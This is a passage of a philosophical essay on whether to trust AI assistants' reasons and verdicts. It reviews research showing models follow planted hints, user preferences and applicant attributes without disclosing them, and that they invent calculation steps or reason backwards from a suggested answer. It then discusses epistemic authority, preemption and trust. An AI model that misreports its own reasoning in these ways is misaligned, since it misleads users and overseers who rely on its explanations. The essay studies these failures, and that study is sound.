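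Young's models did better on average, acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 switches. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. It was 79.4% for a stolen answer key, 53.9% for the professor's opinion, and 35.5% for a claim that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

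These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. The 69.7% comes from a single model that judged whether each trace relied on the hint. When Young instead searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models, the rate for the same switches was 82.6%. For the professor hint, it rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. Most traces evidently mention the professor, but it is much harder to judge whether they attribute the answer to the professor's opinion. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice its rate in 2025. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

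*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to reconsider option C and find an argument for it. A trace that gives this argument omits what prompted the search, but it may still describe the steps that led to the answer. The hint test detects one kind of omission, in cases where a misleading hint has already changed the model's answer, so we can't infer from Young's results that about 70% of all traces are accurate.

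### What the user gets to read

Users mostly read the answer, which leaves out more than the reasoning trace does. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint and searched the trace and the answer separately for words connected with the hint. Such words appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%.

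Much of this gap may be due to brevity. The prompt told the models to select one option, and in most cases from the models with the largest gaps, the visible answer was a single letter, which gives no reasons and so can't give false ones. Other cases are more worrying. On a medical question, DeepSeek-R1's trace noted that high blood sugar encourages bacteria, which supported option B, but the model chose the hinted option D, which said that diabetic patients are less prone to mineral deposits on catheters. Its visible answer explained that diabetes dilutes the urine and so leaves fewer minerals to build up, an argument that did not appear in the trace. Someone reading only that answer would have had no reason to suspect a hint.

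Ordinary users give assistants access to their emails and notes, even though they don't plant hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 open-weight models about matters such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Evidence of the user's leanings appeared either in the user's message or in material fetched by a software tool, such as the user's emails. Some versions stated the preference outright, while others left the model to infer it. Depending on the version, 43% to 58% of answers took the user's side.

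Gema and colleagues then checked whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer, a stricter test than whether it mentioned the preference. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the preference came through a tool rather than a message, and also when they had to infer it. The share of answers that followed the preference with no such record was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tools than for messages. Instructing the models to give the source of each piece of information narrowed this difference for seven models and widened it for four. A tenant who lets an assistant search old emails might therefore get an answer slanted in the tenant's favour, with nothing in the trace to show it.

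### Looking inside the model

Anthropic's researchers have compared a few of Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanations with what the model was computing. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), they identified patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how these patterns affected one another and the output. They could also suppress a pattern to see whether the output changed.

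When Claude added 36 and 59, it used two paths at once. One estimated the sum and the other worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that Claude's explanation differed from what it did because models learn to explain arithmetic from explanations people have written, but have to develop their own ways of doing it.

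The researchers also found both accurate and invented steps in the model's written reasoning. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model went through the intermediate step it wrote down. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of it. If the user suggested a final answer, the model worked backwards to find intermediate steps that would lead to that answer. These are a handful of examples from one small, older model. Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so the researchers could have missed a calculation.

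Models might still have some access to their own workings. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers inserted the pattern for a concept into a model's activity and asked whether it noticed anything. The models sometimes reported the insertion accurately. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) suspected that the models were only detecting that something was odd. They added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without anyone altering its internal activity. Four open-weight models often reported tampering in this condition too. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models from the original experiments, and they conclude that there isn't enough evidence to show that models can introspect.

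Training can also change how accurately models describe themselves. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models learned a new behaviour long before they could report it faithfully. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, cites several studies in which training made models' self-reports more faithful. The failures described above may therefore result more from how developers have trained models so far than from limits on what models could do.

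### People misreport their reasons too

In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position, and almost all denied that it could have affected them. Turpin's models similarly favoured the first option and justified it on other grounds.

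In the choice blindness experiments, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They sometimes secretly swapped the photographs, then asked people to explain their choice while looking at the face they had rejected. Most people didn't notice, and some explained the choice by features that only the rejected face had. Psychologists call such sincere but invented explanations confabulation.

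These experiments don't show that people can't give reasons. When a shopper says "I chose these because they're softer", she makes one claim about the stockings and another about herself. The experiment shows that she can't reliably report what caused her choice, but she could still defend her claim about the stockings, or withdraw it when someone points out that all four pairs are the same. In Brandom's account, a speaker who is challenged has to support the claim but doesn't have to report how they came to make it. An assistant that misdescribes its own workings could also meet that requirement, although nobody should then trust what it says about those workings.

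This defence has a limit, because philosophers distinguish having good reasons for a belief from holding the belief because of them. If an assistant's stated reasons never influenced its answers, it would be arguing for conclusions that no argument could change. The tenant can partly test for this by challenging the reason. Suppose the tenant shows that the rule on wear doesn't apply to carpets, and the assistant still answers "no" but gives a new reason. One such reply proves little, since there can be several good reasons for a claim. But if this happened with every reason the assistant gave, the tenant would be right to conclude that the reasons had no influence on the answer.

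### When the difference matters

The school method of addition proves that 36 and 59 make 95, even though Claude used another method, and anyone who can add can check it. Mathematicians also guess results before they find the proofs, and this doesn't make the proofs weaker. An explanation can also be honest when the justification is poor. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes told the user openly that the professor's opinion had overridden its own reasoning, but the professor was wrong.

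A sound argument may be enough for the tenant who wants to know whether the landlord can charge for the carpet. Someone who wants to know whether a decision was fair also needs to know whether the stated reasons were the ones that produced it. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on job, loan and university applications. They made pairs of applications that differed in a single attribute and looked for attributes that changed decisions without appearing among the stated reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair, its stated reasons treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem for one applicant and as outweighed by good creditworthiness for the other. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where religion had changed the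 decision.

The effects were small, and Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic influence, fair or not. Even so, a loan officer who read only one of the decisions might have found it reasonable. Checking its argument would not have revealed the influence of religion, because the fault was applying different standards to the same finances, which someone can find only by comparing decisions.

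Faithfulness also matters to anyone who wants to predict what an assistant will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested how much explanations help with this. A model first answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted what it would say about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. Mayne and colleagues measured the improvement as

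gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

For example, if explanations raise the accuracy of predictions from 80% to 85%, they remove a quarter of the errors, so the gain is 25%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations of the same answers by other models, even stronger ones. This suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks.

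But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that it followed a principle against active intervention. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

These results are compatible with the hint experiments. Mayne and colleagues mostly tested ordinary considerations, such as a patient's age, while the hint experiments test for influences that would make a poor justification. An explanation can describe the ordinary considerations fairly well and still leave out those influences. The tenant could probably use "ordinary wear is not chargeable" to predict what the assistant would say about faded curtains. It would help much less in predicting whether the assistant would have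 given the landlord a different answer to the same question.

### Whether to stop asking

Lack and colleagues conclude that people should be "actively discouraged" from asking models for reasons, and that courses on using AI should warn against it. Their paper is conceptual and relies on other people's experiments. They accept that traces can make a model's output more accurate and easier to moderate, but they object to presenting traces to users as explanations.

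They argue that step-by-step reasoning makes a model seem to think. This makes it possible for people to defer to the model, and a widespread belief that AI is cleverer than people makes it likely. Seeming to think isn't enough by itself, since people think too and we don't ask just anyone to calculate a dose of medicine. Lack and colleagues hold that a tool deserves authority only if its users understand well enough what it can and can't do. An unfaithful explanation makes users feel that they understand the tool when they don't. They may also infer from its good performance on one task that it is competent at others.

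Better explanations would not fully answer this objection. Lack and colleagues point out that a model can explain faithfully how it reached a wrong answer, and the user may accept the answer anyway. They recommend relying on evidence of performance, and borrow a comparison with drugs from the philosopher Alex London. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective.

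The best reply is that "Why?" can be a request for a justification, while most of their argument concerns explanations of how the model works. If the assistant names the statute behind its "no", the tenant can look it up, whatever process produced the citation. A tenant who has learned not to ask can only accept or reject the answer, which makes the assistant more of an oracle. The comparison with drugs also works better for a tool with one job, such as reading chest scans, than for a general-purpose assistant, because the assistant's overall record can't show whether it took the lease into account in this answer.

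Lack and colleagues could reply that models only produce text that looks like justification. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues against views of this kind, holding that imitating step-by-step reasoning is itself reasoning because it can produce new information. The tenant can check whether a statute supports the claim without settling that dispute. The gains that Mayne and colleagues measured show that models' reasons carry some information even when taken as explanations.

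The reply works less well for people who can't check what they are given. Lack and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations made people more likely to follow wrong advice. How often this happens depends partly on how an assistant displays its reasons. But the danger they describe comes mainly from treating those reasons as an account of how the model reached its answer, and a narrower warning would address it. Users could learn to ask "What supports this, and where can I check it?" and to give little weight to answers to "How did you work that out?"

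## When an assistant's verdict should replace one's own judgement

A tenant who can't look up the statute has only the assistant's "no" and whatever they already thought about the deposit. Suppose the tenant had assumed that the landlord could charge, because the lease says so. A preemptionist would say the tenant should stop relying on the lease once an authority has answered, while on the total evidence view the lease still counts, though possibly for very little.

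### From orders to beliefs

The idea of preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who wanted to explain how someone can be right to follow an order without first deciding that it is a good one. In one of his examples, two people take a dispute to an arbitrator. They expect the decision to rest on each side's reasons, and they agree to follow it instead of arguing those reasons again. In Raz's term, the decision preempts those reasons. Weighing it against them would count them twice, because the arbitrator has already taken them into account. Raz thought that someone normally has this kind of authority over you if following their instructions would help you act better on the reasons that apply to you than working things out yourself would.

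Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief in 2012. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, describes two tests that Zagzebski adapts from Raz. I should take someone as an authority if I conscientiously judge that believing what they believe is more likely to give me a true belief, or one that survives my own careful reflection, than working it out myself. From these tests she derives the preemption thesis: if an authority believes a claim *p*, that fact is a reason for me to believe *p*, and it "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p" instead of being added to them. Zagzebski says that replacing a reason doesn't mean ignoring it. The tenant may still remember the clause in the lease, but no longer bases any belief on it.

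A tenant who loses before an arbitrator can pay for the carpet and still think the decision was wrong, but nobody can believe an answer while thinking it wrong. This weakens the comparison between following an order and believing an answer. An arbitrator's decision also has to end the dispute, so both sides have a reason to drop their arguments even if the arbitrator is no wiser than they are. A tenant who is only deciding what to believe about the lease has no such reason to stop thinking about it, so the case for letting an assistant's verdict replace the tenant's own judgement has to rest on accuracy.

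### What makes something an authority

Jäger's full definition of authority, a version of which Lange adopts, is relative to a person S, a domain D, a time *t* and an epistemic good G, such as knowledge or understanding. A source A is a recognised epistemic authority for S if and only if S truly believes both of the following:

- A is able and prepared to help S reach S's goals in D, as far as G is concerned.
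- A has this ability because, at *t*, A is in a substantially better position than S to obtain G in D.

Because the tenant's belief that the source is more reliable must be true, a convincing fraud is not an authority. An excellent system that the tenant wrongly dismisses is not one either, because the tenant lacks that belief. The gap in reliability must also be large, so Jäger would not normally count a source that is right 80% of the time as an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

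Expertise differs from authority, at least on Alvin Goldman's influential account. Goldman's expert has a great many true beliefs about a subject, and has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about it than most people do. In Michel Croce's example, a grandmother is her grandchild's authority on how fish breathe, though she isn't an expert on fish. Conversely, an expert who can't or won't help laypeople is not their authority.

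This definition doesn't explicitly require an authority to have beliefs, but many philosophers assume it must. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, summarises the usual argument that language models can't be authorities. An authority knows or understands far more than a novice, which requires states such as belief, and language models have no such states. Rico Hauswald thinks this argument shows that the standard account of authority needs revising. He points to similarities between users' relationship to AI and novices' relationship to human authorities, which Alnasser and colleagues summarise as asymmetries of knowledge, opacity and deference. On Hauswald's functional account, deferring to a model means treating its output as a strong enough sign of the truth to adopt the view it suggests. This is appropriate if the output is reliably related to the truth.

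Mizrahi objects that language models are "bullshit machines", borrowing the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talk produced without concern for the truth. Hauswald's reply in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective is titled *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?* The question is a good one, because a thermometer gives the right temperature without any concern for the truth. Training may favour answers that please people over correct ones, but researchers can measure how much this harms accuracy. Mizrahi also argues that nothing can be an authority if it can't take responsibility for its outputs. Responsibility matters more to a tenant with a complaint than to one deciding whether the assistant's "no" is true, although people who will have to answer for a claim may take more care over it.

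A harder problem for Hauswald is that a thermometer also seems to meet his conditions for deference. If all reliable instruments are authorities, the tenant learns nothing new from hearing an assistant called an authority. Jäger's requirement that an authority be prepared to help with the person's own goals might distinguish an assistant from a thermometer, because an assistant can fit its answer to the tenant's question.

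Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that accuracy alone can make an AI system an expert. They draw on virtue epistemology, which assesses thinkers by their intellectual abilities and character, and argue that expertise requires understanding and abilities that AI systems lack. But they think a person who successfully makes such a system part of their own thinking can form a hybrid agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. Any duty to defer, in their view, concerns this hybrid and not the machine. According to the University of Zurich's *New Publication*, which announced the article, AI on its own can have only "weak authority" in certain contexts. This may put them closer to Hauswald than they first appear, as he also gives machines less standing than a human authority. A housing lawyer who uses an assistant well might form such a hybrid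 with it, but a tenant without a lawyer still has to decide how much weight to give the assistant's "no".

Whether an authority needs belief or understanding depends partly on what the person wants from it. If they want a true answer, it seems to be enough that the authority is in a substantially better position than they are to get it right. Someone who wants to understand tenancy law needs a source that can tell good reasons from bad ones, but even this source may not need to believe the answer. Jäger describes a "Socratic authority" who may not know the answer but can offer new reasons and show how they fit with the old ones.

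### Whether an assistant is like an expert

Some philosophers defend deference to AI by comparing it with deference to people. They argue that patients accept a diagnosis even though they can't follow their doctor's reasoning, so the opacity of an AI system shouldn't prevent people from deferring to it. Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, rejects the comparison. Experts and AI systems may both be opaque to some degree, but Boisseau denies that this makes both of them black boxes that laypeople should trust in the same blind way.

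Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the comparison was meant to show only that AI could be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also suggest that AI is a new kind of case, in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. The distinction between experts and authorities supports their first point, because the grandmother has authority without expertise.

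A lawyer and an assistant may both be opaque to a tenant, but that is still a poor reason to defer to either. Another lawyer can usually follow the first lawyer's reasoning, and Lange argues that even experts who don't explain themselves work within a shared framework that lets others partly reconstruct their reasons. Another lawyer could also check the argument an assistant writes, but not whether that argument led the assistant to answer "no". Opacity is a drawback of relying on either source, so the tenant needs evidence that the source is usually right to justify deferring to it.

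### The track-record argument in numbers

Raz's main argument for preemption uses this kind of evidence. If I follow an authority who makes fewer mistakes than I do, my rate of mistakes falls to the authority's. He concludes that I can reach that level "only by allowing the authority's judgment to preempt mine altogether". Popowicz gives an example in *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*. If an authority is 78% confident of a claim and I mix in my own doubts, I will end up less than 78% confident, even though the authority is by hypothesis more likely than I am to have the right figure.

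In an invented example, an assistant answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and the tenant does so 70% of the time. "Yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct beforehand, and the tenant's mistakes are independent of the assistant's. The average results for 100 questions would be as follows.

| | Tenant right | Tenant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 63 | 27 |
| Assistant wrong | 7 | 3 |

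A tenant who always follows the assistant gets 90 of the 100 answers right. Another tenant combines the assistant's opinions with their own. The tenant and the assistant agree on 66 questions, and their shared answer is right on 63 of these, or 95%. They differ on 34, and the assistant is right on 27 of these, or 79%. Since 79% is well above half, this tenant also accepts the assistant's answer every time and gets 90 right. So Raz is wrong that only full preemption can bring the tenant up to the assistant's level. Giving the two opinions equal weight would do worse, but equal weighting is not part of the total evidence view.

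The preemptionist tenant should be 90% confident in the assistant's answer whether or not it matches their own first thought, while the other tenant should be 95% confident if it matches and 79% if it doesn't.

This can affect what they do. Suppose the assistant says "no", the deposit is $1,000, and the landlord offers $850 to settle. A tenant who refuses gets the full $1,000 if the assistant is right and nothing if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, refusing is worth $900 on average, so the preemptionist always refuses. The other tenant refuses when their own opinion agrees with the assistant's but takes the $850 when the two differ, because refusing is then worth only about $794. Over many such disputes, this tenant averages about $919, compared with $900 for the preemptionist.

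If the tenant is only guessing, with a 50% chance of being right, the assistant's answer is 90% likely to be correct whether or not the tenant agrees. This fits the view of the moderate critics of preemption whom Jäger describes. They accept preemption for a person who has no idea of the answer and knows that the authority is highly reliable, but deny that authority always requires it.

### Facts the assistant lacks and errors it shares

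In the example, the tenant had nothing better than a general ability to answer such questions. But the tenant may know that there is an iron-shaped burn in the carpet and have forgotten to mention it. If the assistant says "no" in 1,000 cases without knowing whether there is a burn, it will be right in 900 and wrong in 100. If burns occur in 2% of the cases where the landlord may not charge and in 40% of those where the landlord may, 18 of the right answers and 40 of the wrong ones will be in cases with a burn. When there is a burn, then, the "no" is right in only 18 cases out of 58, or 31%. A tenant who let the verdict replace this reason would accept the wrong answer more often than not. To reverse the assistant's verdict, a fact has to be more than nine times as common in cases where the landlord may charge as in cases where the landlord may not, so most of what the tenant knows about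 the flat will not be enough.

Popowicz contrasts asking the physicist Peter Higgs about subatomic particles with asking a doctor about an illness. A layperson's observations of everyday objects are almost certainly irrelevant to quarks, and Higgs has made them too. A patient, however, knows about symptoms the doctor can't observe and what would make a treatment worthwhile. The tenant is more like the patient. The tenant could tell the assistant about the burn and ask again, as Lange recommends, but an assistant may change its answer only because the user brought something up.

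Independence may also fail because the tenant and the assistant share mistakes. The tenant's first opinion might come from a popular web page that repeats a myth about deposits, and the assistant may have learned it from the same page. The next table keeps the assistant at 90% and the tenant at 70%, and varies only how often the tenant is wrong when the assistant is wrong.

| Tenant also wrong in | Assistant right when they agree | Assistant right when they differ |
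|---|---|---|
| 30% of the assistant's errors (independent) | 95% | 79% |
| 75% of its errors | 90% | 90% |
| All of its errors | 88% | 100% |

In the middle row, the tenant's opinion adds no information once the assistant has answered, so the preemptionist's 90% is exactly right. In the bottom row, the tenant shares all the assistant's mistakes and can disagree with it only by making a further mistake. The assistant is therefore right whenever they disagree, so agreement makes its answer slightly less likely to be correct.

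These figures also show a gap in Katherine Dormandy's argument against preemption. As Jäger presents it, an authority's verdict and a further reason together support a claim better than the verdict alone, provided that the two are consistent and logically independent and don't make each other less likely. The agreeing opinions in the bottom row meet all three conditions, yet together they give less support than the assistant's verdict alone. The further reason must also add information that the verdict doesn't already reflect. Whether it does depends on where the tenant and the assistant get their opinions. A tenant who learned most of what they know about housing law from assistants is likely to be well below the top row.

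### Ignored evidence

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend a version of preemption that allows for cases like the burn. As Hexsel describes it in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, a layperson who discovers how confident an authority is in a claim has a reason to be equally confident. The layperson should then set aside their own evidence from the authority's field, unless they have reason to believe the authority has ignored it, but should still count evidence from outside the field.

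They argue that it would be irrational for the layperson to adjust their confidence because of evidence the authority has, such as the lease clause. If the layperson did so, even slightly, they would end up more or less confident than the authority. But the layperson has reason to think that the authority has gathered and assessed the evidence better, so they would be choosing a level of confidence that they had reason to think was less accurate.

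This works well when the authority has read the lease, but it is much less convincing when an assistant has only a two-line description of the dispute. Human authorities don't always make clear what they have considered either. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense and told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route. When Bocheński asked why, the instructor got into his plane and took off. Bocheński eventually followed, without knowing whether the instructor had considered his reasons for the original plan.

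Jennifer Lackey proposes that laypeople could follow an authority except where they know, or are sure, that it is wrong. Grundmann replies that laypeople are often sure of false things, and Hexsel adds that they can rarely know that an authority is wrong about anything interesting. Both are right about questions concerning the statute, but less obviously right about questions concerning the carpet, because the tenant has seen it.

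Constantin and Grundmann discuss a similar case, in which an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but a layperson looks up on a clear evening and sees nothing. They say that looking is at least as good a method as the astronomer's, so the question is no longer in the astronomer's domain. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then also lose authority over the question if the layperson did see the comet, which seems wrong. Whoever is right, the tenant can give great weight to the assistant's account of the rule on wear and still decide by looking whether the carpet is worn or burnt.

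### Bad authorities and lost grounds

Lackey also worries about people who choose their authorities badly through no fault of their own. Someone raised among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that the group's leaders are more likely to be right than she is. Preemption would then remove the reasons that might have led her to reject their views. Jäger answers that these leaders are not in a better position to know the truth, so on his definition they aren't authorities. That protects the definition but doesn't help the follower, who can't tell that they aren't authorities. Grundmann suggests signs that laypeople can use without knowing the subject: other authorities disagree, the supposed authority makes logical mistakes, or its claims conflict with what other disciplines have found. Jäger grants that these signs may help in some cases, but in a thoroughly corrupted society they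 may all be missing.

Another of Lackey's examples is an American gynaecologist who used his position to assault patients over 30 years. If he assured a patient that a procedure was standard, preemption would seem to require her to believe him and set aside her alarm. Hexsel replies that when the doctor is lying to cover an assault already under way, the patient has not learned what he believes. Preemption applies only to an authority's beliefs, so she may use all her evidence.

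Preemptionists cannot give that reply about assistants if we replace "belief" with "output", as Lange does when formulating a preemptionist view of AI before rejecting it. If an assistant writes "no" because the tenant plainly hoped for that answer, the "no" is still its output. A preemptionist could require that the output match some truth-tracking state inside the model, but users cannot check whether it does.

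Even a good authority can leave a person worse off in one respect. A tenant who already believed "no" because they knew the rule on wear had a good reason for a true belief. If they let the assistant's verdict replace that reason, they believe "no" because the assistant does. Dormandy and Jäger object that this cuts a belief off from its proper grounds. Popowicz adds that it may be psychologically impossible to keep thinking a reason is good while giving it no influence. Zagzebski accepts part of this loss because she thinks people who must choose between having more true beliefs and having beliefs that reflect all their reasons should choose more true beliefs.

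Her answer is reasonable if the tenant only wants to know about this deposit. But Jäger points out that good teachers want pupils to see which of their own reasons were good and where they went wrong, rather than swap those reasons for the teacher's opinions. If the landlord writes back with a new argument, the tenant will struggle to answer it with only the verdict, but may be able to if they know why wear is different from damage.

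### Lange's conditions for withholding deference

Lange thinks that these objections apply more strongly to AI than to people. Users who know that a system often beats human experts may assume that it has already considered everything they know. The system also doesn't hesitate as an unsure expert might. Many systems give a verdict without reasons, so a user who replaces their own reasons with the verdict gets none in return. This last point applies more to a program that classifies X-rays than to an assistant, which gives plenty of reasons.

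Lange therefore defends a total evidence view. In practice, the user defers by default, and withholds or reconsiders deference in any of four situations:

1. The question lies outside the domain for which someone has validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is systematically biased or keeps making errors.
3. A human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

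This view is closer to Constantin and Grundmann's position than its name suggests. The fourth condition resembles their exception for ignored evidence. When none of the four conditions holds, the user defers, and it is unclear what the user's own reasons still contribute. Under a stricter total evidence view, the tenant would become more confident when the assistant agreed with them and less confident when it didn't, even if none of the conditions held.

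The fourth condition is probably the one ordinary users can apply best. The tenant can scroll up and see whether the conversation mentions the burn, whereas Bocheński could not check this with his instructor. The tenant may still leave out something important, such as the age of the carpet, because they don't know that it matters, though a good adviser would ask about it.

Disagreement between authorities is harder to handle. Watson (2025) argues in *Expert Authority and Objectivity* that the public is not equipped to adjudicate between experts who disagree. Lange's condition requires the tenant only to judge whether the other source is comparably reliable, not to decide which source is right, but that also takes some knowledge of the field. The tenant can easily consult a second assistant, but it is hard to know how much weight to give its answer. If two assistants are each right 90% of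 the time and make independent errors, an answer they share is right about 99% of the time. If developers trained both on much the same text, the figure may be barely above 90%.

To meet the second condition, the tenant would need to know about the assistant's past errors. But people usually learn of an error only when it causes trouble, and many don't look for errors. Alnasser and colleagues cite a finding by Kapania and colleagues that users in India often treated AI judgements as correct whatever the stakes.

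The first condition may rule out general-purpose assistants, because nobody has validated them for everything people ask. Lange accepts that few current AI systems will easily qualify as authorities, though he says narrow medical imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation come close. His case against belief-based accounts of authority relied on the impression that AI systems already serve as authorities, so this concession weakens it.

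A tenant who can't apply the conditions can still use the assistant's "no". *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* observes that people can rely on experts without believing them on their authority. The tenant might ask the landlord in writing for the whole deposit, which would do little harm if the assistant is wrong, and get other advice before turning down the $850.

### Which track record counts

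The 90% in these examples was assumed, and the right figure for a real assistant is hard to determine. An assistant might be right about 95% of general questions on tenancy law but only 70% of questions about unusual lease clauses. If four in five questions are general, its overall accuracy is 90%, but the tenant is asking about an unusual clause. If the tenant is also right about such clauses 70% of the time, and their errors are independent of the assistant's, they should consider both answers equally likely to be right when they disagree. If they relied on the overall figure, they would be 79% confident in the assistant's answer.

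The record on lease clauses in the tenant's own country would be more relevant still, and the record on carpet clauses there even more so, but narrowing the class of questions this way soon leaves too few checked answers to give a useful figure. Personal experience has the same problem. If a tenant has checked 20 answers and found 18 correct, the success rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. Those 20 answers may also be atypical, since people tend to check the answers that are easy to check.

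An assistant's verdict can also depend on how the question is worded. Lange notes that language models' answers to multiple-choice questions can change with the order of the options, which makes the models less like human authorities. If the assistant answers "no" when the tenant asks and "yes" when someone puts the same question on the landlord's behalf, there is no single verdict for the tenant to defer to. The tenant can easily test for this by asking in several ways, each in a new conversation. Conflicting answers are a good reason not to defer, while consistent ones are weaker evidence in the assistant's favour, because it may repeat the same mistake each time.

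Even a reliable accuracy figure for the right kind of question may justify less confidence in a machine than in a person. *Trustworthy AI* argues that classifications by machine learning systems differ so much from human judgements that our justification for accepting them can be weaker than it seems. People have some sense of when a lawyer is likely to make a mistake, for instance on a new statute or a complicated lease. An assistant may handle both well and then get a question wrong that looks easy, so the tenant can't adjust the 90% according to how hard a question looks.

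Jäger defines authority as relative to a time, and his reason applies to software as well as to people. In his example, a doctor whose advice has always been sensible one day recommends taking 4,000 pills, and her record doesn't oblige the patient to keep treating her as an authority. Developers replace the models behind assistants every few months, often under the same product name, so a record from last spring may belong to a different system. To give the tenant a figure worth relying on, a developer or an outside tester would have to publish results for the current version by country and type of question, including how often rewording a question changes the answer.

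## Trust, reliance and taking advice

A published accuracy figure would help the tenant decide how far to rely on the assistant, but it would not settle whether the tenant can trust the assistant, because most philosophers think trust involves more than expecting something to work.

### Relying on something and trusting it

Annette Baier drew this distinction in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). In one of her examples, shoppers who no longer trust in each other's goodwill still rely on fear of the security guards to keep others from poisoning the food on the shelves. Baier held that people who trust someone accept being vulnerable to that person's ill will or indifference, but don't expect either. If they encounter either, they feel betrayed, whereas someone who merely relied on a habit or a machine is disappointed when it fails.

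On this account, the tenant can rely on an assistant but can trust it only if it is capable of good will. Trust in the company is easier to explain, since the people who run it can care whether tenants get honest answers. Baier also held that a relationship of trust is morally unsound to the extent that one party depends on something in the other that would weaken if the other knew of this dependence. Suppose a company keeps its users partly because they mistake the assistant's agreement for good judgement. Users who learned this would presumably value the agreement less, so the relationship would be unsound to that extent, even if most of the answers were correct.

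In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), C. Thi Nguyen argues that trusting something can mean relying on it while no longer asking whether it is reliable. This kind of trust doesn't involve good will. Climbers trust their ropes in this way, and many people trust their online calendars. Nguyen thinks it makes sense for people to feel betrayed by a phone, much as they feel betrayed by their own memory, because they have made the phone part of how they think and act. A tenant trusts an AI assistant in this sense if, after months of using it, they no longer consider checking its answers.

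People have to trust many things this way, because nobody has time to question everything they depend on. Magnus accepts that users can take this attitude to a chatbot but argues that they shouldn't, because belief in its output should rest on reflection and Nguyen's attitude is "a disposition against deliberating". Reflection and unquestioning trust can be combined if the reflection comes first, as when a climber inspects the rope on the ground and then stops thinking about it while climbing. But a rope has a single use, whereas an assistant answers many kinds of question. Finding that its recipes are reliable gives the tenant little reason to stop checking what it says about leases.

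### Taking someone's word for it

The assurance view of testimony builds on the idea that people can let each other down. A footprint is evidence that someone walked by, whether or not they meant to leave it, but Richard Moran argues that a speaker's word gives the hearer a reason to believe something because the speaker freely takes responsibility for its truth. Edward Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust, so a hearer who refuses to believe a trustworthy speaker slights them. Benjamin McMyler emphasises that hearers who accept what they are told can pass later challenges back to the speaker. All three accounts require a speaker who takes responsibility for what they say. On this view, if assistants cannot assert anything, the tenant has not received testimony, however accurate the answer is.

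Other philosophers think it is enough that the words reliably indicate the truth. Jennifer Lackey tests the assurance view with an eavesdropper. Suppose a housing adviser tells the tenant that the landlord can't charge, and a flatmate overhears. The adviser didn't invite the flatmate to trust anything, but the flatmate seems to have just as good a reason as the tenant to believe the claim. Lackey concludes that the adviser's assurance adds nothing to the evidence.

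As a defender of the assurance view can point out, only the tenant may complain if the adviser was careless. But this concerns what the adviser owes the tenant, not how likely the claim is to be true. The two views therefore conflict less over assistants than they first seem to. An assistant's user, like the flatmate, may have good reason to believe the answer even though nobody has given the user their word that it is true.

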